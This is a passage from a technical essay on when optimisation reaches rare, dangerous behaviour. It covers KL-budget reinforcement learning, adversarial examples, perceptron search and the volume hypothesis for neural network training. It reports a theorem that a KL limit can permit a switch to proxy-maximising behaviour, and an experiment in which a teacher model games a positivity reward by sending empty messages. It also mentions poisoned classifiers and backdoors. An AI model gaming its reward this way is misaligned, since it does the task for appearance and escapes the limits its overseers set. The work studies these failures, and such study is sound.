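where $d$ is a constant. The last term is the hardest to interpret, but since $v$ can be any value below the best, one can often choose it so that the product is a simple number. The proof goes like this:

1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave.
2. Add an instruction to it: once $E$ has happened, search for a policy that scores above $v$ and follow it. Call the length of this addition $\Delta$ bits.
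3. The modified hypothesis starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Since $E$ had never happened, the two have predicted everything so far equally well, and no amount of data has changed that ratio.
4. The imitator therefore gives at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its probability to a switch to the high-scoring policy after $E$. A system trained by reinforcement learning can make that switch for a single payment of $\Delta$ bits and owes nothing more afterwards.

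This argument does not depend on whether people would ever behave that way. More training data helps only because more simple events will already have occurred, so the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

They call $d$ small, but it includes the code for a search and for Bayesian prediction. If the whole addition took 100 bytes, the switch would require 800 bits, or about 555 nats. So the theorem doesn't show that a total budget of 20 nats would fail in this way. But if the budget were an average of 20 nats per conversation, 28 conversations would allow 560 nats, which is enough for the switch. The theorem also assumes that the system can find the high-scoring policy, and that satisfying the proxy this well is bad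 for people.

### The silent teacher

To see whether something similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. They trained a system to play the teacher, which received a reward between 0 and 1 after each student reply, based on another model's rating of how positive the reply was. The unmodified Mixtral model played the student and also served as the base distribution. They limited the system's total divergence from the base distribution to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation, instead of applying a fixed penalty.

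With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then usually sent empty replies too, each of which counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5. Because short turns left room for more replies, this produced a high total reward. The first few empty turns used much of the budget, but after that the base model assigned high probability to more empty turns, so continuing the pattern added little divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. With a budget of 10 nats, it sent empty messages less reliably.

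GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the less optimised teacher:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

With a total divergence budget of 10 nats, empty turns were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones. With 20 nats, they were more frequent in longer conversations, even though the same budget was spread over more tokens and the divergence per token was lower. Switching to empty turns adds to the divergence, but each later empty turn adds very little. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

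A policy that always behaves in a way the base model would choose with probability $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000, diverges from the base model by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the base model overestimates the probability of this simple behaviour, and the training exploits the error. But nobody counted how often the behaviour occurs in Mixtral's training data.

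The experiment tests only part of the theory, as the researchers acknowledge. Silence is simple in itself, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximises the objective. The harm was also limited to the teacher being unhelpful. The experiment does show that a strict-looking budget can permit a complete change in behaviour when the new behaviour is easy to continue.

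### Imitation without reward

The same reasoning supports a more hopeful view of systems that only imitate. If an imitator gives a hostile plan a probability of $2^{-100}$ and a developer simply samples from it, the plan will essentially never appear. A system trained by reinforcement learning with a budget of 100 bits could produce the plan every time. Cohen and colleagues also note that simple inhuman behaviour is unlikely when one samples from the imitator, but that a system trained on reward can benefit from seeking it out.

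Pure imitation can limit the probability of behaviour that people never show. If people never do anything in some set $B$, and their divergence from the imitator is $\varepsilon$ nats, the imitator's probability of $B$ is at most $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. A divergence of a thousandth of a nat per conversation therefore allows such behaviour in at most one conversation in a thousand. Training reduces this divergence directly, without using a reward that someone might have specified wrongly.

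One in a thousand isn't reassuring, however, for a system that has millions of conversations. The divergence also has to be small in the situations where the system is used, and a model can predict people very well on its training data but poorly in circumstances those people never faced. People also do harmful things, and a faithful imitator will do them at about the same rate. Finally, a developer who keeps only the most successful of the imitator's answers reintroduces selection. Taking the best of 1,000 samples could raise a probability of $2^{-100}$ to about $2^{-90}$, which is still negligible, but could raise one in a thousand to 63%.

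### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping reinforcement learning but changing the imitator. Their *pessimistic imitator*, based on earlier work by Cohen and others, keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator then takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1, and it defers to a person with the remaining probability of 0.3.

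If the set includes the correct hypothesis, the imitator is never more likely to take an action than the people are. A system's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the people, so any limit on the first also applies to the second. The imitator gives probability zero to anything the people would never do, so no finite limit allows the system to do it. With a suitable setting, designers can make the probability that the correct hypothesis stays in the set forever as close to one as they choose.

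This guarantee requires the designers to include every hypothesis whose weight is above a cut-off, which must be lower than the prior weight of the correct hypothesis. If describing human behaviour takes a million bits, the correct hypothesis has a prior weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the designers may have to include so many rivals that the system requests help most of the time at first. The requests become rarer, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over unlimited time is finite. But nobody can compute the imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a few trained models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

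The proposal also protects only against things people would *never* do. If people would do something once in 7.3 billion attempts, even a perfect imitator gives it that probability, and a KL limit of 1 nat still lets reinforcement learning raise it to 5%. Preventing that would require both a better imitator and a limit on how much more likely any single behaviour can become.

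## Search that moves step by step

Many systems use *local search*, which starts with one candidate and improves it in small steps instead of choosing from a pool of finished candidates. Gradient descent does this when it adjusts a network's parameters, and so does a programmer who changes one line and keeps the change if more tests pass. Whether the search reaches the dangerous set depends on how far that set is from the starting point and whether the score improves along the way.

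### Rare sets can be close

In high dimensions, a set can be extremely improbable and still lie near almost every point. The *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, which Boris Tsirelson and Vladimir Sudakov proved in the 1970s and Christer Borell proved independently, gives the exact limit. Let $x$ be a point in $n$ dimensions whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Let $E$ be any set with probability $p$, and let $d(x,E)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $E$. Then for every $\varepsilon\ge0$,

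$$P\big(d(x,E)\le\varepsilon\big)\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a single standard normal draw falls below $t$.

For a set with a probability of one in a billion, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about −6.0. To cover 99% of points, the sum inside the brackets has to reach 2.33, so $\varepsilon$ is about 8.3. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, so even in 10,000 dimensions, 99% of points are within about 8.3 units of the set, whatever its shape. For comparison, a typical point in that space is about 100 units from the centre, and two random points are about 141 units apart.

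| Probability of the set | Bits of rarity | Half of all points are within | 99% of points are within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 1 in $10^{18}$ | 59.8 | 8.8 | 11.1 |
| 1 in $10^{100}$ | 332 | 21.3 | 23.6 |

The distance to dangerous behaviour grows only as roughly the square root of its rarity in bits, so making one-in-a-billion behaviour a billion times rarer moves it less than three units further away.

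The sets furthest away are half-spaces, such as all the points whose first coordinate is above 6. 99% of points have a first coordinate above −2.33, so raising that coordinate by at most 8.33 moves them into the set.

No set can do better, because of concentration of measure. The distance from $x$ to $E$ changes by no more than $x$ moves, so it is almost always within a few units of its median. If the median distance were 20, the probability that $x$ lies in $E$ would be far below one in a billion. The mathematics behind the claim that danger is rare therefore also implies that it is close to a typical $x$.

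The coins behave similarly if distance means the number of coins someone would have to turn over. About 99% of runs have at least 463 heads, so turning over 137 coins or fewer would make any of these runs dangerous. By comparison, two independent runs differ in about 500 coins.

A short route can still be hard to find. In the half-space example, only one direction out of 10,000 leads straight to the set. A move of 8.3 units in a random direction typically changes the first coordinate by about 0.08.

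### Blind and guided search

Suppose a search wants at least 600 heads and the score is the number of heads. A blind search tosses all 1,000 coins afresh each time, and needs 7.3 billion tries on average. A local search picks one coin at random, turns it over, and keeps the change only if the number of heads goes up. When $k$ tails remain, it takes $1000/k$ tries on average to hit one of them. Starting from 500 heads, the expected total is therefore

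$$\sum_{k=401}^{500}\frac{1000}{k}\approx 223.$$

Picking the best of 223 fresh runs could make danger at most 223 times more likely. Local search has a much higher limit because each try builds on the last. Suppose someone decided in advance, without looking at the score, which of $T$ changes to keep and which to undo. Starting from a random run, the result would be another random run, with the usual chance of 600 heads. There are $2^T$ such lists of decisions, and the search follows one of them based on the score, so it can multiply the chance by at most $2^T$. This limit first exceeds 7.3 billion at $T=33$.

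Step-by-step search helps only if partial progress raises the score. Suppose instead that the score is 1 for one exact sequence of 1,000 coins and 0 for every other. Unless the search is already one coin away from that sequence, no single change improves the score, so a search that keeps only improvements stays where it started. If it also accepts ties, it wanders at random and takes about $10^{301}$ tries, as blind search does. A cleverer method would not help much, because each failed try rules out only one sequence.

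| Score | Target | Fresh random runs | One coin at a time, from 500 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | At least 600 heads | 7.3 billion | 223 |
| Number of heads | All heads | $10^{301}$ | 6,800 |
| 1 for at least 600 heads, otherwise 0 | At least 600 heads | 7.3 billion | 110 billion |
| 1 for one exact sequence, otherwise 0 | That sequence | $10^{301}$ | About $10^{301}$ |

The targets in the second and fourth rows are equally rare, at 1,000 bits each. In the third row, local search that accepts ties is about 15 times worse than blind search, because each run nearly repeats the one before and most random changes lead back towards 500 heads.

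A behaviour's rarity in bits is therefore a poor guide to how long a local search will take to find it. A test suite gives the search a slope to follow if it reports how many tests passed rather than only overall success or failure. A slope can also arise unintentionally. In Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical energy grid, each safety threshold that the agent loosened would prevent a few more shutdowns, so its score could improve steadily on the way to an accident.

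### Errors next to ordinary images

In 2018, several groups used isoperimetry to explain *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Image classifiers that did well on ordinary photographs failed on copies that people couldn't tell from the originals. Errors were rare among ordinary inputs, but nearly every ordinary input was close to one the classifier got wrong.

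Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied a deliberately simple case in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). They trained networks to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. One network made no errors on 20 million random points (*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, 2019), but a step-by-step search along the spheres still found points it misclassified. The researchers also proved that the average distance to the nearest error has an upper limit that depends only on the error rate, not on the kind of model. The only defence against small changes to the input on this dataset is therefore to make errors much rarer.

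Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images, which they treated as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value, scaled from 0 to 1. They consider a class of images to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let $U$ be the highest probability density of that class, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has $U=1$. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or within distance $\varepsilon$ of an image that the classifier puts in another class, with probability at least

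$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

For an evenly spread class, a distance of 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. A small colour image with 3,072 pixel values is a point in a cube with a diagonal of about 55, so a distance of 1 is tiny.

Real images are far from evenly spread. If each of the 3,072 values varied over only a tenth of its range, $U$ would be $10^{3072}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached about 34. That is more than the typical distance between two images of pure noise, which is 23. The theorem is correct in both cases, but whether it matters depends on the density of real photographs, which nobody knows.

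*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves the most general version, which covers any space where every set with at least half the probability is close to nearly all points. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, concentration implies that at least half of all inputs are near an error, and applying it again shows that nearly all are. When an input consists of $n$ independent parts, changing on the order of $\sqrt n$ of them is enough to reach an error from nearly any input.

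The same paper treats a training set as a point in a high-dimensional space. Suppose that training on a random set of $m$ examples gives the model a bad property with some small probability, which shrinks no faster than an inverse power of $m$. Then replacing roughly $\sqrt m$ of the examples with other, correctly labelled ones can make the property nearly certain. This shows that such replacements exist, but not that they are easy to find. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images form a concentrated space.

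Later work mostly concluded that geometry was only part of the explanation. Shafahi and colleagues had already found that the number of dimensions wasn't decisive. Enlarging pictures of handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels increases the change needed to fool every possible classifier in exact proportion to the picture's overall size. Classifiers of small colour photographs were also much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with about the same number of pixel values. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of the photographs, and called the question in their title ill-posed.

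*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that produces a nearly perfect classifier for the concentric spheres, even on altered points. This doesn't contradict Gilmer's theorem, which places no limit on a classifier without errors.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) explains that the concentration of the data limits how robust any model can be. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real datasets and concluded that it was not the only reason existing classifiers fail. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts a large share of its probability into a small volume. Photographs may well satisfy this condition, since almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise.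 A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry" and says it does not rule out robustness for real images.

The geometry fits much better if the randomness is noise that researchers add themselves, because then they know the distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of an image. If a classifier with a flat decision boundary gets a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error to the clean image is at distance

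$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, an error rate of 1% and 3,072 pixel values, the noisy copies are about 5.5 units from the original, but the nearest error is only 0.23 units away.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but the formula predicted the distance to their nearest errors fairly well. For one photograph of a panda, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies for a miniature poodle. Those copies were about 31 units from the original. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 units away, and a step-by-step search found one at 0.189.

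Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from noisy images to their nearest errors. For a given error frequency, the isoperimetric inequality limits how large this distance can be, without any assumption about the boundary. All five models they tested were close to that limit. Training on altered images moved errors further away on the small-image dataset, mainly by making them less frequent in noise. Rarer errors are therefore somewhat further away, but for them to be much further away, they must be almost completely absent.

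### Searching for the likeliest answer

A search that scores outputs by the model's own probability can also end far from ordinary behaviour. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne (2019) studied a system that translated English into German. Such systems usually rely on *beam search*, which extends several promising partial translations word by word and drops the rest. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote an exact search that always finds the most probable output. For more than half of the sentences, that output was the empty string.

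This can happen even if the model almost never produces an empty translation when it samples. Suppose it gives an empty output a probability of 1 in 10,000. If it gives each of the 20 words in its favourite full translation a probability of 0.6, that whole translation has a probability of $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000. Millions of other acceptable wordings share the rest of the probability, each with less. Samples will be full translations 9,999 times out of 10,000, but the likeliest single output is still the empty one. Like the run of all heads from a 90% coin, it lies outside the typical set because it is too probable. (The high-reward text that Kwa and colleagues found was atypical for the opposite reason.)

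Beam search had been producing good translations partly because it failed to find the output the model scored highest. A developer who tested the system only with beam search would have seen little sign of the problem, and could have exposed it by installing a better search, without changing the model.

### Successes that are unlike most successes

It is clear where the search ends up in these examples, but mathematicians took decades to work this out for a puzzle called the *binary perceptron*. A perceptron is a model of a single neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs yes or no according to the sign of the total. In the binary version, every weight is +1 or −1. The puzzle is to find $n$ weights that give the required outputs for $\alpha n$ random patterns, where $\alpha$ is the *density* of constraints. Solutions exist up to a density of about 0.833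 when $n$ is large.

Each pattern halves the chance that a random setting of the weights works. With 1,000 weights and 100 patterns, that chance is $2^{-100}$, or 100 bits of rarity, so blind search has practically no chance of finding a setting that works.

Local search looks hopeless too, because nearly every solution is isolated. Physicists predicted this from 1989 onwards. Mathematicians had proved it by 2021 for a symmetric variant, in which each total must lie within a band around zero. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, have now proved it for the original puzzle as well. At every positive density, all but a vanishing share of solutions have no other solution within $\delta n$ changes of weight, for some constant $\delta>0$. The core of the argument is a count:

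1. Change $k$ of the $n$ weights in a solution. Each pattern's total shifts by an amount of order $\sqrt k$.
2. Totals are spread over a range of order $\sqrt n$, so a given pattern has a chance of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ of ending up on the wrong side.
3. With $\alpha n$ patterns, the chance that none of them does is about $e^{-c\sqrt{nk}}$, for some constant $c$.
4. There are $\binom nk$ ways to choose the $k$ weights. While $k$ is a small enough fraction of $n$, that number is too small to make up for the factor in step 3, so usually no neighbour survives.

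The hard part was showing that this holds for a typical solution of a typical puzzle. Gong and Li made the number of patterns random, which makes certain counts independent, and used the fact that adding a pattern can only remove solutions.

Yet simple algorithms solve the puzzle. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues noted four of them in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015). These succeed up to densities between 0.69 and 0.75, in time that grows little faster than the size of the problem. The team found that the solutions such algorithms reached weren't isolated. A random walk could travel a long way from each one by changing one weight at a time and passing only through other solutions. The team's calculations, which used non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, showed rare regions packed with solutions.

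They also had a local search score each setting by estimating how many solutions lay near it. Ordinary simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, took exponentially longer as the puzzle grew. With the new score, the search succeeded up to a density of at least 0.65, in nearly linear time, because the score showed which small changes led towards solutions, as in the coin example.

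*Binary perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021) proves part of this picture. At low enough densities, a connected cluster of solutions stretches almost all the way across the space, so changing one weight at a time can lead from one solution to another that differs in nearly every weight. In the symmetric version, the cluster contains an exponentially small fraction of all solutions. The paper's algorithm finds a member of such a cluster in time of order $n^2$. It gives most weights arbitrary values, then sets the rest in blocks, choosing each weight by majority vote among the patterns that still need the most correction.

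They also proved that solutions which satisfy every pattern by a margin almost always belong to large clusters. Such a solution can still satisfy every pattern after a few changes, whereas an ordinary one only just satisfies many of its patterns.

The perceptron complicates the earlier argument about hard goals. The share of successful plans that are dangerous predicts what a system will do only if the system draws plans at random until one succeeds. A step-by-step search may instead find its plans in a tiny, unrepresentative part of the successful ones, and those plans could be nearly all harmless or nearly all dangerous, whatever the overall share. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) points out that efficient algorithms don't need to sample typical solutions.

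### Regions that stay out of reach

Until recently, it was unclear whether algorithms merely happen to miss the isolated solutions or have to miss them. In *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) answered this for *stable* algorithms, whose answer barely moves when the patterns change very slightly. Such an algorithm has a probability of at most about 0.842 of getting close to an isolated solution. A stable algorithm that finds some solution almost every time has a near-zero probability of finding an isolated one.

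The proof shows that after a slight random change to the patterns, the neighbourhood of an isolated solution can't reliably contain exactly one solution. A stable algorithm gives nearly the same answer before and after the change, so if it reliably found an isolated solution both times, that neighbourhood would reliably contain exactly one. A stable algorithm therefore can't reliably find isolated solutions both times.

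A ceiling of 0.842 on the success rate still allows an algorithm that works 80% of the time, which would be very useful. Gong and colleagues reply that any ceiling below 1 is evidence of difficulty, because good algorithms almost always succeed when random puzzles of this kind are easy. Lowering the ceiling to zero remains an open problem. They expect several of the best algorithms to be stable, but only some have been proved stable.

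An older explanation of why search gets stuck is the *overlap gap property*. Two solutions' overlap measures how many weights they share. A puzzle has the property, in its simplest form, if any two good solutions are either very similar or very different, with nothing in between. This defeats stable algorithms in the following way:

1. Take two unrelated sets of patterns and change the first into the second in many tiny steps.
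2. A stable algorithm's answer moves only slightly at each step.
3. Its first and last answers are very different, because the two pattern sets are unrelated. At some stage, therefore, its answer is at an intermediate distance from the first one.
4. If no good solution to the first puzzle has a good solution to any later one at that distance, the algorithm must have failed somewhere.

Researchers often use groups of several solutions instead of pairs, which can rule out algorithms at lower densities. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) notes that a large class of algorithms satisfies the stability condition.

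Solutions may exist at densities far above those where efficient algorithms can find them. In the symmetric perceptron, each pattern requires a total between $-\kappa\sqrt n$ and $\kappa\sqrt n$. With $\kappa=0.01$, solutions exist up to a density of about 0.14, but efficient algorithms are proven to find them only at densities of order $\kappa^2$, or 0.0001. The same paper reports stronger evidence that no efficient algorithm can close the whole gap. An efficient method for typical puzzles would also solve the worst cases of certain lattice problems, which researchers believe to be hard.

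The situation is less clear for the original perceptron. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) reports that no known efficient algorithm works near the limit of 0.83, but that better algorithms might close the gap. Researchers also disagree about which feature of the solutions marks the point where algorithms fail. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) compares the overlap gap with *local entropy*, the density of solutions around a given solution, which Baldassi and colleagues used as their score. The two approaches make similar predictions at low densities in the symmetric version.

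A problem can have the overlap gap property and still be solved efficiently. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) cites the example of finding the shortest path through a network. The property rules out particular kinds of algorithm, but other algorithms can still succeed by exploiting the structure of the problem.

To use such a barrier as a safety argument, a developer would have to show that the dangerous outcomes lie behind it and that the barrier stops every kind of search the system can run. The second condition is particularly hard to show for a system that can write its own search programs.

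## Training as a search over models

Gradient descent is a local search in which each candidate is a whole model. A network with a million parameters corresponds to a point in a million-dimensional space, and training moves that point until the network fits its data. Networks at a vast number of other points fit the data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. Whether training is likely to produce a dangerous model depends on which of these points it tends to reach.

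According to the *volume hypothesis*, the chance that training produces a given kind of model is roughly proportional to the volume of parameter space that kind occupies, counting only models that fit the data. Training would then be like drawing networks at random and keeping the first that fits. If dangerous models occupied a billionth of the volume that fits the data, about one training run in a billion would produce one. But if training tends to end up in certain small regions, volume may be a poor guide to what it produces.

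### What volume measures

Draw a network's parameters at random, as developers do before training starts, and let $P(f)$ be the chance that the network computes the function $f$. Then discard every network that gets a training example wrong. If $f$ fits the training data $S$, its share of what remains is

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the chance that a random network fits. Let $Q(f\mid S)$ be the chance that a training run ends at $f$. The volume hypothesis is that $Q(f\mid S)\approx P(f\mid S)$.

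The conditioning ceiling of $1/P(S)$ is too high to help here, because $P(S)$ is tiny. A network guessing at random between two labels would fit 10,000 examples with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$. Whether dangerous models have 33 or 3,000 bits of rarity among random networks therefore makes little difference. The useful quantity is the share of the volume fitting the data that dangerous models occupy.

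Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate that a random draw of parameters would behave almost identically to Pythia-31M, a small language model with 31 million parameters, about one time in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is about 39 bits of rarity per parameter. Pythia-31M isn't dangerous, but the estimate shows how rare a trained model can be among random ones. Random networks are useless but benign, like Marklund and colleagues' uninformed policies, so their harmlessness is no evidence about trained models.

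### Why volume favours simple functions

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, each +1 or −1. If a function requires 100 of them to have particular values and works whatever the other 900 are, it takes up $2^{-100}$ of all possible parameter settings. A function that requires 200 particular values takes up $2^{-200}$, which is about $10^{30}$ times rarer. Functions that need less of the network take up far more of the possible settings, which researchers call *simplicity bias*.

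*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) used this to explain why large networks do well on new data even though they could memorise their training examples. In tests on Boolean functions (which turn a string of ones and zeros into a single one or zero), two variants of gradient descent found each function about as often as random sampling would. The paper also reported possible signs that gradient descent and random sampling sometimes differ.

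Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a theorem about a hypothetical learner that picks a network with continuous parameters. It picks uniformly at random from all the parameter settings that fit $n$ training examples, with no preference for simple ones. If the network has width $W$ and depth $D$, but a smaller one of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the data, then with high probability the chosen network's error rate on new inputs is at most of order $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $W=1{,}000$, $D=10$, $w=10$ and $d=3$, $wdWD$ is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million parameters. The small network fits inside the large one in so many ways that these copies occupy far more of the parameter space than the networks that fit the data but generalise badly.

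A similar bound holds when some of the training labels are wrong. Madhow and Wang prove this by constructing a network that follows the true rule almost everywhere and has a narrow spike at each wrong label. They don't expect a random network to contain such spikes. But the construction illustrates a limit of the guarantee, which covers how often a network errs on ordinary inputs. A network that misbehaves only when its input contains a rare password could easily satisfy it.

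### Comparing trained and random networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two distributions function by function in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). SGD, or *stochastic gradient descent*, is the standard form of gradient descent and computes each step from a small batch of examples. In their main experiment, they trained a network with about 1.9 million parameters to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They ran the training a million times from different starting points, stopped each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly, and recorded its answers to 100 test images. They counted two trained networks as the same function if all 100 answers matched, so there were $2^{100}$ possible functions.

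Random networks almost never fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues couldn't sample ones that did directly. Instead they drew a million functions from a *Gaussian process*, which approximates random networks and is exact only when the layers are infinitely wide.

The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 99.96% of the random sample and 97.7% of the trained networks. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.61% for the random sample and 1.88% for the trained networks. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other kinds of network, other variants of gradient descent, and other data, including film reviews and pictures of clothing.

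This is strong evidence about common behaviour but weaker evidence about rare behaviour. Functions outside the 913 made up 0.04% of the random sample and 2.3% of the trained networks, so training was nearly 60 times as likely as random sampling to produce one of them, though some of the difference may come from the Gaussian-process approximation. A million draws provide very little information about any function with a probability far below one in a million. The experiment also identified each function only by its answers on 100 inputs, so it could not have distinguished a network that misbehaves on some other input from one that never misbehaves.

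In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients. One of their methods, *guess-and-check*, draws random parameters until a network fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues found that, with few training examples, such methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and concluded that good generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the optimiser.

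*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this result to the network's architecture. In its experiments, the result held with a different measure of error, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions. Some networks fit the data but generalise badly, though random sampling rarely finds them with ordinary architectures.

Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny datasets. If a random network has even odds of getting each label right, fitting 32 examples takes about 4 billion guesses, and fitting 64 takes about 18 quintillion. Simplicity bias can reduce the number of guesses, but not enough to make the method practical for datasets of realistic size.

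### Where training and volume come apart

Later experiments gave conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes work by Peleg and Hein (2024), who used guess-and-check with up to 32 training examples and found that random networks generalised worse than trained ones. They attributed the earlier agreement to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and normalised the error. Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger datasets and a method from molecular physics, and found that in many cases typical random networks did as well as trained ones or better.

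Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, and wanted to know how many settings of the weights achieve each combination of training and test accuracy. They used the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, which works like this:

1. Start with a guess $g(A,Q)$ for the number of settings that get $A$ training images and $Q$ test images right.
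2. Flip a few weights, and accept the move to a new combination $(A',Q')$ with probability $\min\big(1,\,g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$.
3. Increase the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands, which discourages it from returning there.
4. Continue, with smaller and smaller increases, until the walk visits all combinations about equally often. The estimates are then proportional to the true numbers.

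This took hundreds of hours for each of the networks with more training data. For the smallest network, learning to recognise the ten handwritten digits, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Typical random network that fits | SGD | Gradient descent on all images at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow, which would reconcile the earlier results, but their data don't show that it disappears. Between 300 and 600 images, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. In the table, the typical random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images, but 2.2 times as many with 600. The gap in percentage points shrinks partly because both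 methods make fewer errors with more data.

For rare behaviour, the size of the gap may matter less than how few random networks lie beyond it. The number of networks that fit falls steeply on either side of the typical accuracy, so random sampling would almost never find one several points above it. Algorithms for the binary perceptron find their solutions in similarly rare clusters. The difference was beneficial in this experiment because trained networks generalised better, but it shows that gradient training can regularly produce a kind of network that occupies hardly any volume.

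The effect of network size is also unsettled. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a model reconstructs a table of numbers as a product of smaller tables. It proves that guess-and-check generalises worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. But in the experiments by Pakman and colleagues, wider networks usually did better under random sampling.

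Scherlis and Belrose think that the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, in which training samples exactly in proportion to volume and fit, is probably false. Gradient descent multiplies the spread of starting points in each direction of a valley by $e^{-ht}$ after time $t$, where $h$ is the steepness in that direction. If $h=1$ in one direction and $h=2$ in another, the spreads differ by a factor of 148 at $t=5$, whereas sampling by fit would make them differ by a factor of only about 1.4. They prefer a weaker hypothesis, that training chooses between valleys in proportion to their volume, even if it doesn't do so within them.

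"Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random" estimates the volume around a trained network by picking random directions in parameter space and measuring how far one can move along each before the outputs diverge by more than 0.01 nats on average. A few directions in which this distance is unusually long account for nearly all of the volume, and a simple random sample misses them. The paper therefore uses statistics that the optimiser recorded during training to sample flat directions more often. It is still unknown how close the resulting estimates are to the true volume.

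One test compared an ordinary image classifier with 3.4 million parameters to a *poisoned* one, which was also rewarded for failing on certain held-out images. The poisoned classifier had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the ordinary one's at around step 30,000, when it began to do much worse on new images. This matches the prediction that networks which generalise badly have smaller volumes. But the test doesn't measure how often ordinary training would reach either network. The estimates also have exponents in the millions, so a tiny relative error in an exponent can change a probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

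Scherlis and Belrose hope that measurements of volume will eventually help detect backdoors or scheming. They also suggest that the choice of optimiser affects how far the results of training depart from what volume alone would predict. Some optimisers, such as Adam, partly cancel the advantage that simple functions get from their larger volume, which might explain why these optimisers often generalise less well than SGD.

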